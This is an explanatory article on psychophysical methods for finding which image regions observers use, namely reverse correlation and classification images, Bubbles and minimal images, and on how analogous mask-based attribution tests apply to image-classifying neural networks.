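# Bubbles, reverse correlation and minimal images: how psychophysics found the image regions people use, and what the same tests show about neural networks

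## What it means to ask which part of an image was used

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's answers depend on the physical properties of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a picture. Since the 1970s researchers have used it to find out which parts of a stimulus people rely on, for instance which part of a face they use to identify someone in a photograph. They have added random noise to stimuli and averaged the noise separately for each answer people gave (reverse correlation), uncovered random patches of a picture (the Bubbles method), and cut pictures down to the smallest fragments that people still recognise (minimal images). In the 2010s computer scientists began to ask similar questions about deep neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples.

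These experiments all have much the same design. An observer receives a stimulus and gives an answer, while an experimenter varies the stimulus from trial to trial and records which variations go with which answers. The observer can be a person, an animal, a mathematical model or a network, which from here on means a deep neural network trained to recognise images unless another task is named. A person's answer is usually a word or a key press. A network's answer is the category to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. When the experimenter covers parts of an image, a mask describes the covering. The mask is an array the size of the image that holds a number for every point, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible).

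### A simple model of an observer

The standard starting point is the linear observer, which reaches a decision by adding things up. Suppose each trial shows one of two signals, X or Y, usually with some noise on top, and the observer has to name it. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, write the model as

$$s = \sum_i I_i T_i + Z, \qquad \text{answer X if } s \ge a, \text{ otherwise Y.}$$

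Here $I_i$ is the value of the stimulus at point $i$, and $T_i$ is the weight the observer gives to that point. Together, the weights form the template. A positive weight means more light at that point makes the answer X more likely, and a weight of zero means the point has no influence. $Z$ is internal noise, which varies randomly from trial to trial, and $a$ is the criterion, the total at which the answer switches. An observer with a low criterion answers X readily, whatever the template.

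The model includes internal noise because people often classify the same noisy image differently when they see it twice, as Ahumada (2001) points out in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. Ahumada adds this noise to the criterion instead of the sum, which doesn't change the predictions.

To judge whether the weights in an observer's template are good, we need an ideal observer, the model that makes the best possible use of the information in the stimulus. When the two signals are known exactly and the noise is Gaussian and independent at every point, the ideal template is X minus Y. Points where the signals are the same get no weight because they cannot help tell the signals apart. Ahumada's measure of efficiency is the squared correlation between the actual template and the ideal one, multiplied by the share of the variation in the decision that comes from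 noise in the stimulus rather than from inside the observer. An observer whose template correlates 0.8 with the ideal, and whose internal noise is as strong as the external noise, has an efficiency of 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.32.

Murray and Gold distinguish the regions that influence an observer's answers from the regions that help the observer answer correctly, though both could be called "used". For example, an observer may give weight to a place where X and Y are identical, and noise there will then affect the answers without making them more accurate. Murray and Gold treat the linear observer as a first approximation to people, who do not always fit it.

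For any observer, the task must be neither so easy that every answer is right nor so hard that every answer is a guess, because in both cases accuracy no longer varies with the stimulus. Experimenters therefore use a staircase, a rule that sets the difficulty of each trial from the answers to earlier ones. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) tabulates several. The simplest rule makes the task harder after every right answer and easier after every wrong one. It settles where half the answers are right, which is no better than guessing when there are only two possible answers. A common alternative makes the task harder only after two right answers in a row. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, the chance of two in a row is $p^2$, and the staircase stops drifting when $p^2 = 1/2$, where $p$ is about 0.707. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences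 in perception and cognition* still described this in 2026 as perhaps the most common staircase design. The staircase can adjust the contrast of the picture or the share of it that a mask leaves visible. The one assumption Levitt treats as indispensable is that right answers become steadily more frequent as the stimulus gets stronger.

### Maps of what a network used

Tests on neural networks usually produce an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Most papers print the map as a heatmap over the image. Mask-based attribution makes the map by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. One form averages over random masks. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) run the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and score each pixel by the network's mean confidence over the copies in which that pixel was visible.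 The other form searches for a single good mask. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) adjust a mask step by step until it preserves the network's confidence while showing as little of the image as possible, or until it destroys that confidence while hiding as little as possible. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) instead finds the best mask of a fixed area, then takes the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen level of response.

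### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful on average

Suppose we want to know whether an observer used the ears to recognise a cat. We can cover only the ears, and if the answer changes, they were necessary. We can show only the ears, and if the observer still recognises the cat, they were sufficient. We can also show random parts of the picture and compare accuracy with and without the ears, which measures whether they help on average. These tests can disagree because the rest of the picture is fully visible in the first, hidden in the second and randomly sampled in the third.

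In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) gave the searching methods two targets: the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) use a stricter definition based on minimal sets of pixels, meaning sets from which nothing can be dropped. One image can have many minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set may not be the smallest.

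A toy case shows how far the answers can diverge. An image has four regions, A, B, C and D. The observer is right whenever A or B is visible and wrong otherwise. (A and B might be the head and the tail of the cat, with carpet and wall for C and D.)

| What the experimenter does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides this region only | still right | still right | still right | still right |
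| Shows this region only | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Shows each region half the time: accuracy with this region visible | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same trials: accuracy with this region hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The averages follow from how often A and B are visible. The observer is always right when A is visible. When A is hidden, the answer depends on B, which is visible in half of those trials. At least one of A and B is visible in three quarters of trials, whether or not C is visible.

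If regions A and B are redundant, either can stand in for the other, and the observer's performance drops only when both are hidden. Hiding one region at a time would therefore suggest that the observer relies on nothing in particular. A search for the smallest sufficient set would return A alone or B alone, depending on where the search started, and would not reveal the other. Averaging would credit A and B equally. All three results correctly describe the same observer, and they differ because "used" was not defined precisely.

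In an averaged map, only the differences between regions are informative. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from some smoothing of the masks, a pixel's *RISE* score is the model's mean output when that pixel is included. Region C in the example therefore scores 0.75 even though it contributes nothing.

Even the differences in accuracy don't distinguish an observer that needs either A or B from one that needs both. The second observer fails if either region is hidden, so neither is sufficient alone. In the random trials, its accuracy is 0.5 with A visible and 0 with A hidden, and it is 0.25 whether C is visible or hidden. Showing A raises accuracy by 0.5, as it did for the first observer. Once the background level is subtracted, the two observers have the same map.

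The linear observer explains the coincidence. Suppose both observers give A and B a weight of 1 each and C and D a weight of 0, have no internal noise, and answer correctly when the total reaches a criterion. The criterion is 0.5 for the observer who needs either region and 1.5 for the one who needs both. They share a template, which the map reflects, but differ in how much of the image they need. When each region is visible in a tenth of the trials instead of half, showing A raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.9 for the either-region observer and by 0.1 for the other. A staircase that held both at 70.7% correct would show the either-region observer about 46% of the regions and the other about 84%, so the share left visible is worth reporting next to any map.

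Real networks often behave like the observer who needs A or B. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided each of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had such a set covering no more than a fifth of the picture. About 30% had more than one, even when sets counted as different only if they shared at most one patch. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), Jiang, Khorram and Li ran a similar search on thirteen networks. The average number of minimal sets per image ranged from 6.8 to 12.6 across the networks, and each set had roughly six to nine patches. Those counts probably overstate the redundancy, since sets that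 differ by a patch or two count separately; the 30% figure is closer to the case of the head and the tail. Jiang and colleagues also found that some networks lost confidence only gradually as patches were removed from a sufficient set, so a plain "right" or "wrong" is a crude summary of how those networks respond.

The size of a sufficient set depends heavily on how much of the network's confidence it has to preserve. When Kelly and Chockler required only that the network's top answer stay the same, their sets averaged about 4% of the image across three networks. A network given one of these sets still labeled a washbasin correctly, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary, and that also reproduced the original confidence, averaged about 53% of the image.

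Unlike the four-region observer, a network can go from a right answer to a wrong one when it is shown more of an image. Kelly and Chockler describe a network that correctly identified a ladybug from a small set of pixels. Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed its answer to a newt, and showing the complete photograph changed it back to a ladybug. So a set of pixels that suffices against an empty background may not suffice with a little more of the picture around it. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger kind of sufficiency, which has to hold across a range of maskings. A staircase can still work despite such reversals if accuracy rises on average as more of the image is shown, but a conclusion about a single image may be wrong.

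An experimenter also cannot hide part of an image without putting something in its place. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. Dabkowski and Gal observe that every substitute adds evidence of its own. For example, a patch of plain green may look like grass and make "giraffe" more likely. The outline of the visible part can also mislead a network. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of picture on a blank canvas may be classified as a balloon. Blur avoids sharp edges, but it removes little from a seashore or a mountain range, where most of the information is in broad areas of light and dark. The result of a test of necessity or sufficiency therefore depends on the replacement, and two laboratories that fill the gaps differently can get different regions from the same network.

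Dabkowski and Gal imagine a collection of images in which polar bears are the only animals that appear with snow. A network can label every polar bear in it correctly by detecting the snow, but its perfect score doesn't show how it would label a polar bear on grass. Whether networks use human-like evidence therefore matters both for trusting them on unfamiliar pictures and for treating them as models of human vision. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) argue that equal accuracy alone cannot justify treating them as such models.

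## From 1971: adding noise and averaging it by the answer given

Hearing researchers had run into the limits of accuracy scores in the 1960s. Their standard model described a person listening for a faint tone in noise as a filter followed by an energy meter. The filter passes only frequencies near the tone, and the listener answers "yes" when the energy that gets through exceeds a criterion. Nobody knew how wide the filter was. One way to estimate its width was to narrow the band of noise and see when the tone became easier to hear. Ahumada (1967) noted in *Detection of Tones Masked by Noise* that this method had produced estimates from 65 to 500 Hz for tones of 800 or 1,000 Hz, and that listeners might change their filter when the noise changes. Another way was to infer the width from accuracy, which assumes that nothing else unknown affects the listener's performance.

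Ahumada instead kept a record of the exact sounds. He taped 60 bursts of noise, each a tenth of a second long, 33 of them with a 500 Hz tone added, and played the tape five times to four listeners. A computer then calculated how much energy each burst would send through filters of eight widths, from 10 to 720 Hz, and Ahumada looked for the width at which that energy best matched the number of times a listener had answered yes. The narrowest filters (10 to 41 Hz) gave the best match for all four listeners when the bursts contained the tone, but wider filters (81 to 303 Hz) did better when the bursts were noise alone. A single fixed filter cannot produce both results, so he proposed a bank of several filters.

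This analysis could only choose among filters that Ahumada had thought of in advance. Ahumada and Lovell (1971) removed that restriction by using multiple regression, which estimates many weights at once, to relate listeners' answers to the energy of the noise at each frequency. A follow-up in 1975 divided the noise by time as well. According to *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025), which describes software for such experiments, listeners gave the greatest weight to the frequency of the tone. They gave negative weights to frequencies just above and below it, and to the moment just before it began, so energy there made a "yes" less likely. People seem to listen for a tone that stands out from its surroundings. An ideal observer would ignore the surroundings when the noise is independent at every frequency, because they then contain no information about the tone.

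### The formula, and why it recovers a template

Ahumada brought the method to vision in 1996. His observers judged whether two line segments were aligned or slightly offset, a task called vernier acuity, while noise varied the brightness of the display. The method gives a weight for each point of the picture, and these weights can be displayed as a picture called the classification image. Murray's *Classification images* (2011) reviews the next fifteen years of work.

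On each trial the experimenter picks one of two signals, X or Y, adds a fresh field of random noise, and records both the noise and the answer. Afterwards the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four classes by signal and answer, averages each class, and computes

$$C = (XX + YX) - (XY + YY).$$

Each pair of letters stands for an average noise field, with the signal first and the answer second. For example, $YX$ is the average noise on trials where the signal was Y and the observer answered X. The averages exclude the signals, so a feature of X cannot enter the map merely because X was on the screen.

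For a linear observer, the expected value of $C$ is proportional to the template. To see why, let $N_i$ be the noise at point $i$, independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise contributes

$$u = \sum_i N_i T_i + Z$$

to the observer's total, where $Z$ is the internal noise, also Gaussian with a mean of zero. The signal adds a fixed amount on top. The observer therefore answers X whenever $u$ exceeds some threshold, and the only effect of switching the signal from X to Y is to move that threshold. Because $N_i$ and $u$ are jointly Gaussian, the expected noise at a point rises in a straight line with $u$:

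$$E[N_i \mid u] = \frac{\sigma^2 T_i}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}\, u.$$

A high total tells us more about a point with a large weight, because that point contributed more to it. Averaging over all the trials in one class gives

$$E[N_i \mid \text{class}] = T_i \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(u)} \cdot E[u \mid \text{class}].$$

Only $T_i$ differs from point to point. The mean of $u$ is positive in the two classes where the answer was X and negative in the two where it was Y. So $XX$ and $YX$ are positive multiples of the template, $XY$ and $YY$ are negative multiples, and $(XX + YX) - (XY + YY)$ is a positive multiple. Internal noise and a bias towards one answer change the size of the multiple but not the pattern.

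In a simple example, an observer gives the three points of an image weights of 2, 1 and 0, and has no internal noise and a criterion of 0. Each point has unit noise, and the signals are so faint that they hardly affect the total. The observer answers X whenever $2N_1 + N_2 \ge 0$. This sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, and its average on trials answered X is 0.80 times the standard deviation, or 1.78. Multiplying this average by each weight and dividing by the variance of 5 gives average noise of 0.71, 0.36 and 0 at the three points. The averages for trials answered Y are the same with a minus sign, so $C$ is about 2.85, 1.43 and 0, in the same 2 : 1 : 0 ratio as the template. If internal noise contributed as much variance as the external noise, the averages on trials answered X would shrink to 0.50, 0.25 and 0, but the ratio would stay the same.

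Errors are especially informative. If an unbiased linear observer is right 75% of the time, the average noise on error trials is three times as strong as on correct trials, because it takes unusual noise to make X look like Y. But there are only a third as many error trials, so their average is less precise.

### How many trials it takes

The averages above are expected values, which a real experiment only approximates. With unit noise and $n$ trials split evenly among the four classes, each point of $C$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $4/\sqrt{n}$. The effect at each point is often small, because no single point has much influence on the answer. If an observer without internal noise weights $k$ points equally, each of those points has an expected value of about $3.2/\sqrt{k}$. For these expected values to be three standard deviations from zero, $n$ must be about 14 times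 $k$. A template that covers 300 points would need about 4,200 trials, or twice that if the internal noise is as strong as the external noise.

Experimenters can save trials by estimating fewer things. The simplest way is to smooth the finished map. In *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000) replaced each pixel with a weighted average over a square of 5 by 5 pixels, which cuts the chance variation to about a quarter. For a feature much broader than the square, this helps as much as running roughly 18 times as many trials, but finer detail disappears. Murray's review also covers priors, assumptions made before seeing the data, such as that neighbouring points have similar weights. Priors reduce the number of unknowns, but if they are wrong, the map will be wrong in the same direction.

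Changing the noise or the task can help too. Experiments that map hearing have often required thousands of trials, and Osses and colleagues report that noise with larger random fluctuations produces clearer maps than ordinary white noise. In *An efficient technique for revealing visual search strategies with classification images*, Tavassoli, van der Linde and colleagues tracked the eye movements of three observers who searched grid-like displays for a simple shape. The researchers needed as few as 200 trials to find the features the observers were using. But the target was small and the task was designed for speed, and most experiments in which people give one answer per noisy picture need far more trials.

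### Observers who do not simply add

The proof assumes that the observer is linear, and people often aren't. Suppose an observer answers X whenever the noise at some point is far from zero in either direction, say above 1 or below −1. Although this point determines every answer, the classification image is blank, because bright and dark noise lead to X equally often and cancel in the average. The squares of the noise at that point don't cancel, and average about 2.5 on trials answered X, compared with 1 over all trials. Murray's review describes methods that detect this kind of influence by analysing squares of the noise and products of the noise at pairs of points (second-order Volterra kernels). An image of 10,000 points has about 50 million such products, so these methods are practical only when the experimenter can limit the analysis to fewer points.

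A nonlinear observer can also produce a map that looks like a linear observer's. If someone watches two positions and answers X when either is bright enough, the map will show positive weights at both, just as it would for someone who adds the two brightnesses. Barth, Beard and Ahumada, in *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, returned to the data on aligned and offset lines and found that they could reject the linear model, even when they fitted it to each observer separately. The first alternative they tested was position uncertainty, in which the observer does not know exactly where the lines will appear and checks several places.

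The same trials can be used to check whether an observer is linear. For a linear observer, the trials with signal X and the trials with signal Y should separately give the same pattern, so $XX - XY$ should match $YX - YY$ except in overall strength. The two can differ for an observer who monitors several places, because noise at the signal's own position tends to decide the answer when the signal is present, while noise at any of the places can cause a false alarm when it is absent. Ahumada's listeners in 1967 showed much the same difference. Narrow filters matched their answers when the tone was present, and wider filters matched them when it was absent.

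### Squares with invisible edges

Gold and colleagues used the method to test whether people use illusory edges when they judge a shape. In a Kanizsa square, four discs with a wedge cut out of each sit at the corners of a square, and people see the square's edges running across the blank space between them. Rotating the discs slightly makes the sides appear to bulge outwards or bend inwards, so the square looks "fat" or "thin". Earlier experiments had shown that people judge fat and thin more accurately when they see a complete square. That could mean that they use the illusory edges, or that they use only the cut edges of the discs but do so more efficiently when the discs form a whole.

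Three observers judged whether a shape was fat or thin in five versions of the task, with 10,000 trials in each. Every disc was rotated by 1.75 degrees. Noise covered the whole 100-by-100-pixel display for half a second, and an adaptive procedure adjusted the contrast of the shapes to keep accuracy at 75%. Gold and colleagues also ran an ideal observer through 10,000 simulated trials of each version to find where the useful information was.

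| Version | What the observer sees | Where the ideal observer's weights lie | Where people's weights lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | thin curves drawn between the discs | includes the drawn curves | along one or two of the drawn curves |
| Illusory | discs only, with illusory edges between them | edges of the discs | blank space between the discs |
| Occluded | a square that seems to lie behind four holes | edges of the discs | blank space between the discs |
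| Textured occluded | the same, with stripes around the holes | edges of the discs | space between the discs, where the hidden edge would run |
| Fragmented | all four discs face the same way, so no square appears | edges of the discs | almost entirely the top-left disc |

In the three versions with an illusory or hidden edge, people's answers depended on noise in places that contained no information about the shape. The maps for these versions were nearly identical to those for real curves. When the arrangement of the discs broke the illusion, the weights in the gaps vanished and all three observers relied on one corner instead. About 10 of the 10,000 pixels in each map should pass Gold and colleagues' significance test by chance. The human maps averaged 327 such pixels, and the sparsest had 139.

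All three observers relied on the vertical sides when they saw a square, perhaps because the instructions called the shapes "fat" and "thin" rather than "short" and "tall". One used both vertical sides, and the other two used mostly the left. People used completely different parts of the display in the occluded and fragmented versions, but contrast thresholds would not have revealed this, because the procedure raised the contrast to about 16% in both.

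Gold and colleagues concluded that the maps trace the edges the visual system fills in. Keane, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields*, agree that noise in those places matters but argue that the maps mark part of the shape's surface. Dark discs make the enclosed shape look slightly lighter than the background. If the noise is also light in the narrow strip that belongs only to the fat shape, the strip may blend into the surface and make the shape look fatter. The effect should then reverse when light elements make the shape look darker.

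Keane and colleagues found that the effect did reverse. They showed rectangles that became visible as eight ovals passed behind them. Two observers completed 10,000 trials in each of six conditions, and 50 more completed 200 in each. Light noise in the strip made the answer "fat" more likely when the ovals were dark, and dark noise did so when the ovals were light. With half the ovals dark and half light, the surface took on no particular shade and the noise had no consistent effect. The pattern was similar whether the sides of the rectangle were illusory or drawn. In a further experiment, they confined the noise to two thin bars inside the strips and told observers to ignore the bars, yet all 15 observers showed the difference between dark and light ovals. The difference disappeared when the top and bottom of the shape looked disconnected and no longer enclosed a surface.

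The condition with mixed ovals and drawn sides poses the biggest problem for the method as a whole. The white sides were plainly visible, and observers needed much less contrast than when the sides were illusory, so they must have used them. The ideal observer's map showed the sides clearly, but the human maps were blank. The experiments of Keane and colleagues leave little doubt that a classification image can be blank where people used something, as it can in constructed examples. A blank area is therefore weak evidence that the observer used nothing there, though a bright area is good evidence that they used something.

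### Letters and faces found in noise

If observers respond to edges that are not there, an experimenter could leave out the signal. Gosselin and Schyns (2003) told observers that a letter S was hidden in some of the pictures, but showed them only noise. They averaged the noise from trials answered "yes" and subtracted the average from trials answered "no". The result resembled an S. Since no S had been shown, the shape must have come from the observers, who answered "yes" when the noise happened to fit what they were looking for. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (2020) describes this as a way to "render" the shape of an expected object, and applies a similar analysis to people who report faces in noise.

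Experiments with pure noise need many trials, because a random field seldom looks much like anything. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022), they typically took thousands of trials per person, and later experiments reduced this to several hundred by adding the noise to a blurred picture of a face. Mangini and Biederman (2004) introduced this base face, and social psychologists adopted it to study impressions of character. In the version that Dotsch and Todorov (2012) used, each trial shows two faces side by side, one with a noise pattern added to the base and the other with the same pattern subtracted. The participant picks the face that looks, for example, more trustworthy, and the experimenter averages the chosen patterns and adds the result to the base.

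The finished picture always looks like a face, even if the participant chose at random, because the experimenter supplied the face and only the averaged noise depends on the participant's choices. To judge whether that noise contains more than chance would produce, the experimenter can compare it with averages from simulated participants who pick at random. Gold and colleagues made a similar check when they compared their count of significant pixels with the 10 expected by chance.

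Many studies instead ask a second set of people to rate the pictures. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two groups imagine a trustworthy face differently. The researcher combines each group's choices into a single picture, shows both pictures to new raters, and tests whether the ratings differ. Cone and colleagues (2021) showed that this two-phase procedure finds differences far too often when none exist. Each picture comes from a finite number of noisy choices, so the two differ somewhat by chance. For example, one may have a slightly broader smile. The raters all see the same two pictures and can agree about the smile, and the researcher then mistakes their agreement for evidence that the groups differ.

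For a rough estimate of how serious this can be, suppose the groups are identical, but the difference between their pictures varies by chance from study to study, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the raters' difference scores. With 100 raters, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 53% of the time. With 400 raters the rate rises to about 75%, because a larger panel detects the chance difference more reliably. It is sounder to make a separate picture for each participant and treat both participants and raters as random samples. Each picture then rests on only a few hundred choices and will be noisier than a group average, so precision has to come from recruiting more people to produce pictures.

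## 2001: revealing random patches with Bubbles

The formula for a classification image compares two answers, which suits a choice between a fat and a thin square, but someone naming a colleague in a photograph has many possible answers. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, avoided this problem by hiding most of a photograph, revealing a few random patches, and recording only whether the observer's answer was right. Over many trials, useful patches are revealed more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

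Gosselin and Schyns tried the method on three judgements of the same faces: who the person is, whether they are a man or a woman, and whether they have an expression. People can make all three judgements from one picture, but the researchers suspected that each depends on different parts of it. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) describes the procedure and results in detail.

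### How the pictures are made

Bonnar and colleagues started with grey photographs of five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. A computer split every photograph into six bands of spatial frequency, which measures how closely light and dark alternate. The unit is cycles per face, where one cycle is a light stripe next to a dark stripe. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as eyelashes. Each band covers one octave, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Adding all the bands together gives back the photograph.

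The bands let the experimenter find out how much detail people need, as well as where they need it. For instance, seeing an eye as a dark smudge might help, or people might need a sharp outline of the lids.

The coarsest band, below about 2.8 cycles per face, stayed visible as a background on every trial, because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identifies a face. A grey mask covered each of the other five bands. The computer punched holes, the "bubbles", at random places in each mask. Each hole was clear at its centre and faded with distance, following a Gaussian curve. At one standard deviation from the centre, 61% of the picture's contrast came through, and at two, 14%. The holes were larger in the coarser bands, so that every hole showed about three cycles.

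| Band (cycles per face) | Standard deviation of a hole (degrees of visual angle) | As a share of the picture's width |
|---|---|---|
| 2.81 to 5.62 | 2.15 | 38% |
| 5.62 to 11.25 | 1.08 | 19% |
| 11.25 to 22.5 | 0.54 | 9% |
| 22.5 to 45 | 0.27 | 5% |
| 45 to 90 | 0.13 | 2% |

Finer bands received more holes, so the average visible area was the same in every band. The computer then added together what showed through the five masks. Because the holes were placed independently in each band, one trial might show a sharp left eye and a blurred mouth, and the next might show no fine detail from either.

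As in a staircase, the program adjusted the total number of holes from trial to trial to keep accuracy near 75%.

### From right and wrong answers to a map

Forty-five students first learned the ten faces from printed pictures until they could give every name, gender and expression correctly twice in a row. Bonnar and colleagues then assigned 15 students to each task. Each student did two sessions of 500 trials without feedback. The analysis used only the second session, by which time the students were familiar with the faces and the procedure.

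To make the map, the experimenter adds up the masks from the trials with right answers and divides the result, point by point, by the sum of all the masks. In the notation of Murray and Gold, where $W_i$ is the value of the mask at point $i$, the Bubbles image is

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} W_i}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} W_i}.$$

Because the holes have soft edges, $B_i$ is the observer's accuracy with each trial weighted by how clearly it showed point $i$. If every point were either hidden or fully visible, $B_i$ would be the accuracy on the trials where point $i$ was visible. Suppose a point had mask values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on three trials, and the observer was right on only the first two. Its score is 1.5 divided by 1.7, or 0.88. *RISE* later used nearly the same sum to score the pixels of an image for a network.

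As in the four-region example, a point that makes no difference has a score equal to the overall accuracy, which here is about 0.75. Bonnar and colleagues calculated a map for each band and each student, then averaged the maps across the 15 students in a group. The diagnostic regions are the places where this average was reliably above 0.75.

### Three tasks, three sets of regions

| Task | Average number of holes for 75% correct | Regions people used | Bands they used most (cycles per face) |
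|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | 33 | both eyes and the mouth, in coarse and fine bands; the chin | 11.25 to 22.5 |
| Man or woman? | 20 | mainly one eye; the mouth, but not its fine detail | 5.62 to 22.5 |
| Expressive or not? | 15 | the mouth, in coarse and fine bands; hardly the eyes | 5.62 to 11.25 |

Overall, the nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth. The tasks differed most in the finest band. In that band, students used the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, only the eye on the left of the picture to judge its gender, and only the mouth to judge its expression. Bonnar and colleagues connect the one-sided gender result to earlier evidence that the right half of the brain, which receives the left half of the visual field, plays the larger part in such judgements.

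These differences between tasks are the most convincing result in the paper, because all three groups saw the same faces and the computer cut the holes in the same way. The regions found for each task depend more on the choice of pictures. The only expression in the set was a happy one, so "expressive or not" amounted to "smiling or not", and the mouth was likely to help. A later experiment, described below, found that people rely on the eyes when faces are fearful.

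The hole counts are harder to compare, because a guess is right half the time with two choices but only a tenth of the time with ten names. To reach 75% correct, a student who guesses whenever they don't know the answer must know it on half the trials in the two-choice tasks and on 72% in the naming task. Part of the gap between 15 or 20 holes and 33 therefore comes from the naming task's stricter standard. The difference between 15 and 20 isn't affected, since both of those tasks offered two choices.

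Bonnar and colleagues also found that people favoured the coarser bands. They argue that the method did not create this preference, because a person who needed fine detail would fall below 75% and the program would add holes until enough detail was visible. But that argument does not address how the paper measured people's use of each band, which was by the share of the face that its diagnostic regions covered. This measure favours coarse bands because their holes are wider. A hole in the band from 5.62 to 11.25 cycles shows almost half the picture's width at half contrast or more, so one useful point there produces a large diagnostic region, while an equally useful point in the finest band produces a tiny one. In the naming task, however, the best band was not the coarsest available, and this result agrees with earlier studies that placed the most useful frequencies for recognising faces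 between 8 and 32 cycles.

For comparison, Bonnar and colleagues built a computer model for each task, which they call an ideal observer. It stored the original photographs, compared each one with the test picture through the same holes, and gave the answer that belonged to the closest match. The model did not represent eyes or mouths as features. The researchers gave it a fixed number of holes, equal to the human average for the task, and added white noise to the pictures until its accuracy fell to 75%.

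The model's maps and the human maps only partly agreed. People relied on a narrower set of regions, not on whatever most strongly distinguished the photographs as arrays of grey values. The comparison is a little uneven because the model's images had white noise added and the students' did not. White noise hides faint details first, so some details that were useful to the students may have been useless to the model. Murray and Gold later raised the broader objection that people may change their strategy when they see only fragments. Gosselin and Schyns had tried to rule this out with a control experiment.

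### Telling a useful region from a lucky one

Any map of this kind will have some points above 0.75 by chance. Take a single region that is visible on 300 of 1,000 trials. The observer answers correctly on 255 of those 300 trials, and on 495 of the 700 trials where the region is hidden. Accuracy is 0.85 with the region and 0.71 without it. If the region made no difference, both figures would be estimates of the overall accuracy of 0.75, and the gap between them would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

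$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{700}\right)} \approx 0.030.$$

The actual gap is 0.143. Dividing it by 0.030 gives a z-score of about 4.8. Chance alone would produce a score that high roughly once in a million tries. With 100 trials instead of 1,000, the same two percentages would give a z-score of only 1.5, which is unremarkable.

A z-score above 1.65 meets the usual 5% standard for one region chosen in advance. But a map of 256 by 256 pixels involves 65,536 tests, and about 3,300 pixels would pass by chance even if the observer used no part of the image. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.8, which the region in the example would only just reach.

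The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be for a Bubbles image, because the pixels are not independent tests. Each hole uncovers many neighbouring pixels at once, so their scores rise and fall together, and a map has far fewer independent chances of a false positive than it has pixels. This correlation also makes false positives more misleading, because they appear as rounded blobs about the size of a hole, and on a face a blob may easily land on a feature such as an eye.

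Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Statistical Tests for Smooth Classification Images*, solved this with random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random surfaces. Their pixel test finds the height that the highest peak anywhere in a map would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. What matters is the number of hole-sized patches that fit into the map. Call this number $R$: the area of the map divided by the square of a hole's width at half its height. For a threshold $t$,

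$$P(\text{highest peak} > t) \approx 0.176 \, R \, t \, e^{-t^2/2},$$

plus small terms for the edges of the picture. If the holes in the map of 256 by 256 pixels have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, they are 47 pixels wide at half height, and $R$ is about 30. The threshold comes to about 3.5, which the region with a score of 4.8 passes comfortably. Holes a quarter as wide would raise $R$ to about 470 and the threshold to about 4.2. An experimenter who wants to see finer detail therefore needs stronger evidence for each point.

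The second test that Chauvin and colleagues describe, the cluster test, uses a lower threshold and keeps a connected patch of pixels only if it is larger than chance would normally produce. It can detect a broad region whose effect is too weak for any single pixel to pass the first test. But it locates the effect less precisely, because a patch that is unlikely to be due to chance as a whole may still include pixels that didn't help.

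The face maps of 2001 came before these tests. Bonnar and colleagues built a separate confidence interval at each location, using the 1% level, which is lenient for a map with so many locations. The eyes and mouth are not in much doubt, because they are large regions that reappeared in later experiments, but a small isolated patch in one of those early maps would be doubtful.

The stricter thresholds also require more trials. If a region is visible 30% of the time and showing it raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, as in the example, it takes about 540 trials to reach a z-score of 3.5. If showing it raises accuracy by 5 points, it takes about 4,400. The 500 trials from each student could therefore have revealed only very strong effects in one person, while the 7,500 trials from a whole group could reveal fairly weak ones.

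### Pigeons

The Bubbles formula needs only right or wrong answers from the observer, so it can compare observers who cannot describe what they see. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons to sort photographs of human faces by expression (happy or neutral) or by sex, and then tested them with faces visible only through random holes. The pigeons used different features for the two tasks, and in each task those features overlapped with the ones Gosselin and Schyns had found people use.

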